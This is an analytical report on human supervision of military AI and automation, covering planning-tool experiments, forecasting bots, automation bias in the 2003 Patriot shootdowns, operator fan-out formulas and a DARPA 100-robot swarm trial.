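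*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six. Some of that improvement may have come from a week of practice, and this is one participant's account rather than a controlled comparison. Ohlund told reporters that analysis of the data was still under way but that early trends resembled previous results (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

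Accuracy matters more in a chain of tools than in a single tool, because a later tool may build on an earlier one's mistake. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time (0.9³). The final result could be right more often than that, because later tools or human operators might catch some of the errors. But testing each tool separately can't show how often they would.

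In a later DASH round, a Space Force leader led a crew of airmen and Space Force personnel. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios while the operators were working. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, and gave operators ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems are a better test of planners, but they will make the percentage of viable plans harder to calculate because experts may disagree about which answers are good.

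### Predicting one's own machines

The documents for DASH 3 included the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. For a weapon that does one thing, that probability predicts performance fairly well, as long as conditions resemble those in which engineers measured it. Predicting the behavior of an autonomous vehicle that chooses its own route, or decides what counts as a threat, takes more than one number.

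McDowell and colleagues expect the problem to get worse. They assume the most capable AI will resemble an "alien" intelligence more than an animal one, which would make it fundamentally difficult for people to understand. They also expect both sides to field new technology quickly and let it keep learning during a war. Soldiers would then work with machines whose behaviour had changed since their training.

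Moltke selected and trained Prussian officers so that they could predict one another's actions without communicating, and McDowell and colleagues want software to help units do the same. In one of their fictional scenes, an enemy jams a major's communications. The major's software suggests new plans and estimates which ones other units are likely to see on their own screens. It warns that a battalion far to the west probably won't have one of the options, so the major looks for a way to contact that battalion.

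The scene is a proposal, not a test result, and it depends on the software in each unit reaching similar conclusions from different and incomplete information. Years of shared education made Moltke's officers predictable. For machines, the closest equivalent would be to run the same software many times in conditions that disrupt it, such as jamming, smoke and false signals, and record how widely its behaviour varies. A commander might sensibly prefer a slightly worse planner that behaves consistently, because other units can coordinate with it when the radio fails.

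### Does cheaper prediction make human judgement more valuable?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that people matter more when software can predict well. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as where an enemy column will be in an hour. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. As software makes prediction easier, demand for data and judgement should rise because decisions use them together with prediction, just as people buy more butter when the price of bread falls.

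The earlier choice between two plans at the bridge shows how this can work. One plan would give up six unmanned vehicles to cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and the other would save them. If forecasts were too poor to distinguish 10% from 5%, the commander would save the vehicles without having to weigh their value. With forecasts good enough to separate the plans, the commander would have to make a value judgement about whether cutting the risk by five percentage points is worth six vehicles.

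Goldfarb and Lindsay don't claim that people will keep every job. They expect the division of labour to depend on how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies a target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

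If commanders can specify their judgement in advance, machines can apply it repeatedly, and power tends to move to the top of the organisation. Otherwise, someone has to decide what to do about each prediction, and that person may be quite junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, add that the good data and clear judgement AI needs may not be available in war, so using AI would bring uncertainty and controversy.

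The DASH experiments support the claim about data. The most successful tool belonged to the company that had prepared its data most carefully, and Claude's example of a bad option involved a missing fact about the weather. The experiments support the claim about judgement less well. When a tool produces 6,000 solutions in an hour, no one can judge each one, so people have to exercise most of their judgement when they set the scoring rule, before the search begins. Their judgement may be more valuable at that stage, but fewer people exercise it, and they do so before they know what the battle will be like.

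AI has also changed since 2020, when Goldfarb and Lindsay described its recent successes as triumphs of prediction and held that machines "lack any understanding about why any of their predictions matter". Language models can now infer some, but far from all, of what a commander's guidance implies. A model could also try to predict a commander's judgement, by estimating how many vehicles that commander would give up to protect the bridge. If such estimates became accurate, people would have less judging to do during a battle, and the economic argument would be somewhat weaker.

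The argument would still keep some of its force. The model would be estimating the commander's values, and the estimate could be wrong in situations the commander had never thought about. The commander would also still answer for the result. So the argument better supports a claim about who has the authority to set priorities than a forecast that armies will need more people to make judgements.

### Bots against professional forecasters

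Forecasting contests are a good check on how far machine prediction has come, because the questions have definite answers and people answer the same ones. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means that the two did equally well:

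| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were ahead (p = 0.935). Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an army that bought an average bot would get much worse forecasts than the top ten bots made.

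The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found that AI likely matches people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reversed his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the claim of parity. It cites the "large margin" by which Metaculus's professionals had won, but that margin had almost disappeared by 2026.

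Good Judgment's better objection is that the AI forecasts follow prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it, so some of the machines' apparent skill may come from information that human traders had already gathered and weighed. This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's emphasis on data, and it matters for war because no market predicts which road an enemy column will take. However, *FutureEval Spring Results* found no clear difference among eleven bots that used the same model but searched for information in different ways, so more searching doesn't always help.

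These contests are good evidence that machines can predict some events well. A commander who dismisses a forecast because software produced it is probably making a mistake, at least when it concerns a public event with plenty of published information. But commanders have much less information about a battle, and some of it comes from an enemy trying to mislead them.

The enemy can also respond to the forecast. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. RAID's tests could not measure this properly, because the wargamers didn't know when they were fighting software and had no chance to study how it behaved. In a harder test, they would know, see its past predictions and fight it repeatedly. If the wargamers learned that the software always predicted tanks would take the fastest road, they would have good reason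 to send their tanks through the forest.

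## What happens to people whose job is to supervise automation?

The Air Force expects a person to check the plans its software produces, and a Patriot operator can veto a launch in automatic mode. Both arrangements work only if people are good at supervising machines. Research on pilots, power-station operators and air-defence crews suggests that even skilled, motivated people often aren't. Their attention fades when little happens, and they lose skills they no longer use. They need time to catch up with events they haven't followed, and they may trust a machine more or less than it deserves.

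### Attention, skill and catching up

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a review for the U.S. Army, reports that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little is happening on it. The captain supervising unmanned vehicles on Hill 210 might watch an empty road from 0400 to 0600, four times as long. Some designers make operators keep a log to stay alert, but an operator can write down a reading without thinking about what it means.

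Over a longer period, people lose skills they no longer practise. This is a recognised problem among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Crews can also lose the habit of teamwork if automation gives them fewer reasons to talk to one another, and they may then coordinate badly when a failure requires them to work together.

A supervisor can keep every skill and still not know what is going on, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. A pilot flying by hand feels the aircraft pull to one side and knows how long it has been pulling, while a pilot who takes over from the autopilot has to work that out first. Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that people in this position notice faults later and take longer to correct them. Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. An autopilot might keep the aircraft straight despite a failing engine until it can no longer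 compensate, and the pilot then takes over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

### Trust that drifts

When automation runs for a long time without mistakes, people tend to check it less. Failures reduce trust, which then recovers slowly, so a supervisor may keep ignoring a machine after engineers have fixed it. According to Hawley and colleagues, this research also found that the more reliable the automation is, the more it harms performance when it finally fails.

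Suppose software makes ten mistakes in every 100 recommendations, and the supervisor catches eight of them, so two get through. An improved version makes only one mistake in 100, but the supervisor has become used to accepting its advice and catches only one mistake in five. On average, 0.8 mistakes now get through per 100 recommendations, so the improvement is clearly worthwhile. But the supervisor used to prevent eight mistakes per 100 and now prevents 0.2, so an army would be wrong to keep counting on that person as its main safeguard.

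### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in the 1980s that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and takes away the practice they need for them. As Hawley and colleagues present the argument, designers install automatic controls because they expect the controls to do the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that the controls are working properly. That person needs a lot of expertise to know what correct behaviour looks like. If designers could specify correct behaviour completely, a computer could do the checking too. People are therefore most useful in situations that nobody specified. These situations demand the most skill, but the machine now does the routine work that used to build that skill.

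The problem may not show immediately, because the first people to supervise a new system have usually done the job by hand. Bainbridge feared that industry was "riding on the skills" of these former manual operators and asked where their successors would learn. A headquarters that automates planning could face the same difficulty when officers who have never written a plan without software have to judge the software's plans.

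Practice in simulators is a partial answer to Bainbridge's argument. It works for failures that engineers know about and can reproduce. It works much less well for faults that nobody has thought of, because nobody can program them into a simulator. The argument is therefore strongest for complicated systems in unpredictable settings, such as weapons in a war.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an unusually detailed account of why. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, and the Army asked his laboratory to study the incidents.

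Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles left crews too little time to control each step of an interception. Hawley thinks success made the Army complacent. It went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training.

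On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers thought it was attacking them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says they acted on the system's recommendation and fired in self-defence.

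A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, adds details that would be very important if true. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had lost power without the pilots knowing. The missile battery had just arrived and lacked full communications, and its crew had about a minute to decide. They would have seen the aircraft labeled as a threat, with no friendly signal, and had little chance to ask anyone else.

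Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery.

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check before firing. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found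 a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. The procedure was meant to ensure that a person made any decision to fire, but nobody on the ground seems to have made one.

### What the inquiries concluded

An Army board of inquiry thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch, and recommended a reprimand. It also criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Cummings and colleagues report that the Army also admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for automatic operation were unclear, and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. The Army described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

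Hawley agrees with the board about training but thinks the reprimand was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army taught them and the evidence that the track was false looked clearer afterwards than it had at the time. Major General Michael Vane had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. Hawley answered that the Army had asked for something people do badly. It had trusted the system naively, trained its crews too little, and failed to see that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

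The design of the job made matters worse because Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

Hawley wrote an unpublished version of the 2005 review in 1992, before the shootdowns, which helps answer the charge that he too was relying on hindsight. A senior warrant officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns told him that the 1992 version had predicted everything that happened. This is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable, but weaker evidence that better training would have prevented both incidents, because a general warning about overtrust does not show what a particular crew could have done in a minute.

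### Did the crews fail, or the software?

A competing explanation is that the supervisors hardly mattered, because the main faults were in the classification software and the missing identification links. Both shootdowns began with a wrong label on a screen. Cummings and colleagues also describe "ghosting", in which Patriot batteries close together produce false targets on operators' displays. They consider the veto period of about 15 seconds too short to resolve such problems.

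Even very accurate software can produce many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery and the software misidentifies one in 1,000 as a missile. The enemy also fires ten missiles, and the software correctly identifies them all. The crew gets 20 alarms, and half are false. A soldier who has heard that the software is 99.9% accurate will probably greatly overestimate the chance that each alarm is real.

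Horowitz and Kahn (2023) combine the two explanations in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They describe how an error in an automated aid started a cascade, which the habit of defaulting to automatic settings had made possible.

The balance seems to differ between the incidents. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado really had a minute to decide, no friendly signal and poor communications, better identification equipment would probably have helped more than better training. The F/A-18 incident supports Hawley more strongly. Interference produced the false track, but launchers on standby could not have fired at it. The battery fired because a person gave an order without understanding what the machine would do next, and training or a clearer display could have prevented that.

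Misidentification is still a danger with newer equipment. In December 2024, a U.S. Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because no alarm sounded. Cummings and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a reliable monitoring aid made fewer errors than people without one. When the aid missed an event or gave bad advice, errors rose significantly, even though reliable evidence against the advice was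 available.

Mary Cummings found something similar in early work on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. She had 64 engineering students match missiles to new targets using a printed table, with and without a computer's ranked suggestions. The suggestions made them faster. But for half the students, the computer's first choice conflicted with intelligence its algorithm could not take into account, and these students made mistakes significantly more often (p = 0.024).

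Time pressure may increase reliance on such tools. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested this with a simulated missile-planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants used the automation more often when short of time, but the researchers found no significant change in their problem-solving strategies. People in a hurry may therefore use a tool more often without leaving the thinking to it.

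In a 2008 experiment on diagnosing faults, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the automated system. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reports that participants who had used the highest level of automation also did worse when they had to return to manual work. The experimenters recommended a medium level of automation wherever people need to keep their manual skills.

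Horowitz and Kahn studied far more people, though on a simpler task. In a survey, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft, whose features were partly hidden. In most of the ten rounds, they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

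People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that learning more helps them recognize its limits.

The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The AI's advice was right about half the time, so the curve shows how readily people deferred to it, not how often it misled them. With only two answers to choose from, such advice was no better than guessing, and participants would have done best to ignore it, though they could hardly have known that.

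### Cadets and civilians

Armed forces already use AI decision support in combat, including in the war against Iran, so it matters whether soldiers behave like these civilians. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves.

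| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow sound AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging automation bias because it covers only cases where the advice was wrong. Cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in 12, and civilians more than one time in six. The adjustment includes practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

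Cadets also responded to how their adviser was described. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and cadets did respond sensibly to what they read. But the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the result can't show whether cadets would notice when a machine performed worse than its description.

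The study can't show that military education caused the difference either. Cadets knew more about AI, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. The civilians' practice scores were barely better than guessing, so some of them may not have understood the task or tried very hard. The statistical adjustment reduces this problem but may not remove it.

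Cadets are not yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers, whose experience might make them more or less prone to automation bias. They also cite surveys in which military participants trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how to use and oversee it. These attitudes are reassuring, but soldiers who favour careful oversight in a survey may still accept a wrong label when they have a minute to decide.

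### When people reject good advice

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject sound advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that cadets and civilians both rejected sound advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and that cadets were no better in this respect.

The figures support this less well than they seem to. The 44.4% for cadets is 229 of 516 rounds. The advice was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or about 258, so cadets would have rejected about 89% of the sound advice they received. That is hard to believe unless the count includes rounds in which a cadet had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

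The analysis appears to include rounds in which the cadets' first answers already matched the AI's advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes 519, almost exactly the number in the analysis. Much of the apparent distrust may therefore be agreement. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. A true rejection rate would count only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

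People have sometimes overridden a machine with terrible results. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Cummings and colleagues instead attribute the shootdown to the crew misreading a complicated system, reporting that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing and mistaking its civilian identification signal for a military one. The crew had already decided that they were under attack and discounted evidence against this, much as the student pilot in Ohio discounted his landmarks. On this account, the crew misunderstood the system more than they distrusted it, so urging them to trust it would have done little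 good.

Too little trust can also be dangerous in air defence. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to control each interception could be overwhelmed. The same crew might need to question the system on a quiet day with friendly aircraft overhead, then rely on it during a mass attack an hour later.

### Which remedies work?

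The first remedy tried on Patriot in 2003, a change in procedure, failed within days, when the order to ready the launchers caused the second shootdown. The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that war, so the rule prevented friendly fire. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, and it was only luck that no more came.

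Adding a second supervisor may catch some mistakes, but Cummings and colleagues cite research showing that teams, like individuals, are susceptible to automation bias.

Adaptive automation has done better in experiments. It changes how much the machine does, giving the operator more to do in quiet periods and more help in busy ones. Cummings and colleagues list studies in which it improved performance and situation awareness and reduced workload. But it is hard to know when to switch. A timetable might return control to the operator for part of every hour, but the enemy could attack then. A computer could instead monitor the operator's brain waves, heart rate and other signals, and one laboratory system identified operators' mental states with more than 85% accuracy. These signals are noisy and vary a lot between people, and when Cummings and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that the method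 worked in real operations.

Designers can also encourage users to check the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective design measures made people question that output and verify it independently. Explanations were less dependable, since simplistic or mentally demanding ones could increase misplaced trust. Independent checking requires time and a second source of information, and the Tornado crew seem to have had very little of either.

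Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend training, better processes and better design in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They propose qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's capabilities and limits. They also warn that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so a qualification can't make up for a confusing display.

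After 2003, the Army changed its Patriot training to include incidents like the shootdowns and to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed this, but in 2017 he wrote that training was still too short and that soldiers changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new software, especially when something unexpected happened. The Marine lieutenants in the ambush experiment had the same trouble with unfamiliar traps.

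Hawley recommends longer, hands-on training with "tough cases" that teach crews when to trust the system. An exercise could mix sound and faulty recommendations without telling the crew which were which, and change the faults each time. Instructors should score both accepting faulty recommendations and rejecting sound ones, because a crew that rejected every recommendation would never follow a bad one but would let real missiles through.

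## How many autonomous vehicles can one person direct, and what must the display show?

Training can prepare someone to question one machine's output, but armed forces also want each person to direct many machines at once. How many one person can realistically direct depends on how often the vehicles need help, how soon the person notices, and how long the help takes. A good display can help the person notice and respond faster, and so direct more vehicles.

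### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can direct before some wait for attention. Robotics researchers have proposed a simple formula for it:

> fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person takes to bring it back up. If each vehicle guarding the river crossing can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs the captain for 30, the captain can help ten others while one works alone, so the fan-out is 300 ÷ 30 + 1, or 11.

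Directing 11 vehicles would take all of the captain's time, and would work only if each vehicle needed help just as the captain finished with the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seven vehicles would keep the captain busy 64% of the time and eight would take 73%, so the four ground vehicles and four drones in the earlier example would be slightly too many.

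Cummings and Mitchell also add the time vehicles spend waiting for attention:

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each vehicle waits 45 seconds before the captain attends to it, the fan-out drops to 300 ÷ (30 + 45) + 1, or 5. Each vehicle works properly for 300 seconds out of every 375 and spends the other 75, a fifth of the time, waiting or getting help, so on average one of the five is below standard at any moment.

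The captain could still direct eight vehicles, but on average 1.6 of them would be below standard, and probably more, because queues lengthen as the fleet grows. That may be tolerable for scout drones over an empty road, but not for armed vehicles with tanks approaching. A fan-out of 5 therefore doesn't mean five vehicles are safe and six are not. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

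### Why vehicles wait

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To compare these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

Each participant used one of four tools. The first was a table of times and targets, and the second showed the same information as a graphic timeline. The third was a timeline that also highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work. The fourth, the most automated, armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

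Failing to notice a problem caused far more delay than queues did, accounting for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, while others let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the tool. The reduction was smallest with the most automated tool, so automation helped but did not solve the problem.

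Unexpectedly, participants using the tool that suggested ways to spread out the work lost track of the aircraft while they kept trying to perfect the schedule. Fixing one conflict sometimes created another. Only three people used each tool, so the comparison between tools is weak. Still, it is plausible that advice meant to reduce an operator's workload can itself take up attention.

Another problem with the formula is that neglect time depends on the person as well as the vehicle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If a vehicle can work alone for 300 seconds but the captain checks it after 120, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 5 instead of 11. If the captain expects it to manage 500 seconds, the vehicle may do nothing useful for the last 200.

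Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. The further the operator's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further the actual fan-out fell below its potential. An army could therefore buy more capable vehicles and gain little if its operators didn't know how long they could leave each one alone. A display might help by showing how long each vehicle can probably continue without attention.

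Even an accurate estimate of how many vehicles one person can direct is of limited use in battle. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, point out that neglect and interaction times help only if supervisors can predict when vehicles will need attention. Combat is often too volatile for that. If jamming or an ambush affects all eight vehicles at once, they will all need the captain's attention together, however long they could have worked alone on a quiet day.

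### Commands to groups

The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike, work independently and get help one at a time. Group commands break these assumptions. If the captain takes 30 seconds to call a play that directs ten drones, each drone takes up only three seconds of the captain's time. Applying the formula to groups instead of vehicles gives 11 groups, or 110 drones.

This estimate is far too optimistic if individual drones also need help. Suppose each of the 110 drones has one problem an hour that the group command cannot fix, such as a blocked route or a faulty camera, and each problem takes the captain 30 seconds. These problems alone would take 55 minutes of every hour. A swarm that large is manageable only if the drones solve nearly all of their own problems or the captain can do without the ones that fail.

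Drones in a group also have problems at the same time. They may get in each other's way at take-off, and a gust of wind or a lost link can affect them all. The average time between problems would then be a poor guide to how many the captain must handle in the busiest minute.

Perkins (2025) extended the newer fan-out model to group commands in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, and found the extended model more accurate than the older ones in three experiments. Perkins concludes that operators need group commands to direct large teams, but that these commands make it harder to see what individual vehicles are doing and to redirect them. This may be a good trade-off for a search of empty fields, but it is a worse one for armed vehicles, because the captain may have to stop one quickly.

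Designers can also put a software supervisor between the person and the vehicles. In the Army's RoboLeader experiments, which Barnes and colleagues summarise, a program monitored several vehicles and suggested changes of plan to a human operator. In one version, the operator supervised a convoy made up of a robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. A software supervisor leaves fewer things competing for the person's attention, but the person also has to judge its suggestions.

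### The swarm trial at Fort Campbell

A much larger test took place at Fort Campbell, a U.S. Army base, in November 2021. It was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker, who belonged to one of the two teams that built swarms for the programme, give a confident "Yes!" to the question in the title of their 2023 paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

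The swarm was made up of small wheeled robots and drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched a mock town for information, used what they found to locate an important target, and then tried to secure it. Imitation enemies and bombs could disable the vehicles, which then had to find a "medic" or return to the launch area before continuing.

The swarm commander stood in a room with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed the town as a three-dimensional model that the commander could turn, enlarge or shrink. Vehicles on the same job appeared in the same shade, and the commander could point at a vehicle to see its task, battery level, equipment and radio link. A ring around each known threat marked the range at which that threat could disable a vehicle.

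The commander started each mission by launching parts of a prepared plan, then called further tactics as information came in. These included surveying a building from outside, exploring its interior, surrounding an area and following another vehicle. The commander could choose the vehicles for a tactic or leave the choice to a program called the dispatcher, which looked for suitable ones nearby. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

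Two commanders shared the work, mostly taking turns in shifts of up to three and a half hours. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, using sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. It classed 377 of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, which is about 3.1%, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2%.

Some periods were much harder than the average. On 16 November, distinguished visitors came to watch, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. About 16% of the estimates were in the overload range during the first 35 minutes, compared with about 5% for the rest of that shift. The commander rated their stress at the maximum shortly before the start.

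The longest continuous overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the commander was trying to get a failing system to work with just 30 simulated vehicles. Troubleshooting can apparently be more demanding than directing a large swarm that works.

Both commanders said choosing individual vehicles increased their workload. One recalled being "stuck in the mud" whenever they couldn't rely on the dispatcher software, with no attention left for anything else. In one shift, the dispatcher could assign either real or simulated drones, so the commander had to select the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger safety staff near the real ones. The case for large swarms therefore depends heavily on whether commanders can trust software to choose the vehicles.

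In the final shift, the two commanders directed the swarm together, one responsible for the west of their area and the other for the east. One felt this reduced their workload, because they trusted their partner to look after the other half. The other felt busier, partly because of the extra talking and partly because it was hard to tell whose order had caused something near the boundary. The algorithm recorded only the first commander's workload, so there is no measurement to compare with the second commander's account.

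Forces can also divide the work by role. *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016) proposes that battle managers and pilots share control of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The battle managers would make broader decisions than the pilots and have more time to make them, so the two groups would need different displays even when looking at the same aircraft. This is a design proposal without experimental results, but it avoids one weakness of dividing work by area, which is that vehicles often cross boundaries on a map.

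### How much does the trial show?

The figure of 100 robots needs qualification. On the visitors' day, the team had 91 real vehicles, and 74 of them took part during the first 35 minutes. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift, but after the team had added 30 simulated ones. At any given time, many vehicles were disabled or waiting for new batteries.

Other shifts used far fewer vehicles; two of the measured shifts had about 30 each. Roughly a sixth of all the workload estimates came from a rainy day when the team used only simulated vehicles in a hotel conference room. The overall overload rate of 3.1% therefore doesn't measure how often someone directing 100 real robots is overloaded.

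One person gave the swarm its orders, while others changed batteries, watched for safety problems and revived disabled drones. A team leader gave the commander instructions, and both commanders said these conversations added to their work. The two commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project for about four years and used the interface for several hours a week. An ordinary officer with only a short course of training might do much worse.

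Recognising objects was unusually easy in the trial because printed tags, similar to barcodes, stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and clues, and the software looked up each tag in a table. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and increase the commander's workload. The trial also couldn't test the hardest judgement in a real town, which is whether the person a drone has found is a fighter or a civilian.

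The design assumed that the commander would have a reliable link with little delay, but the mobile network failed repeatedly. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, and the team kept giving orders anyway. "We were flying blind", one commander said afterwards. An enemy with jammers would try to cause the same problem.

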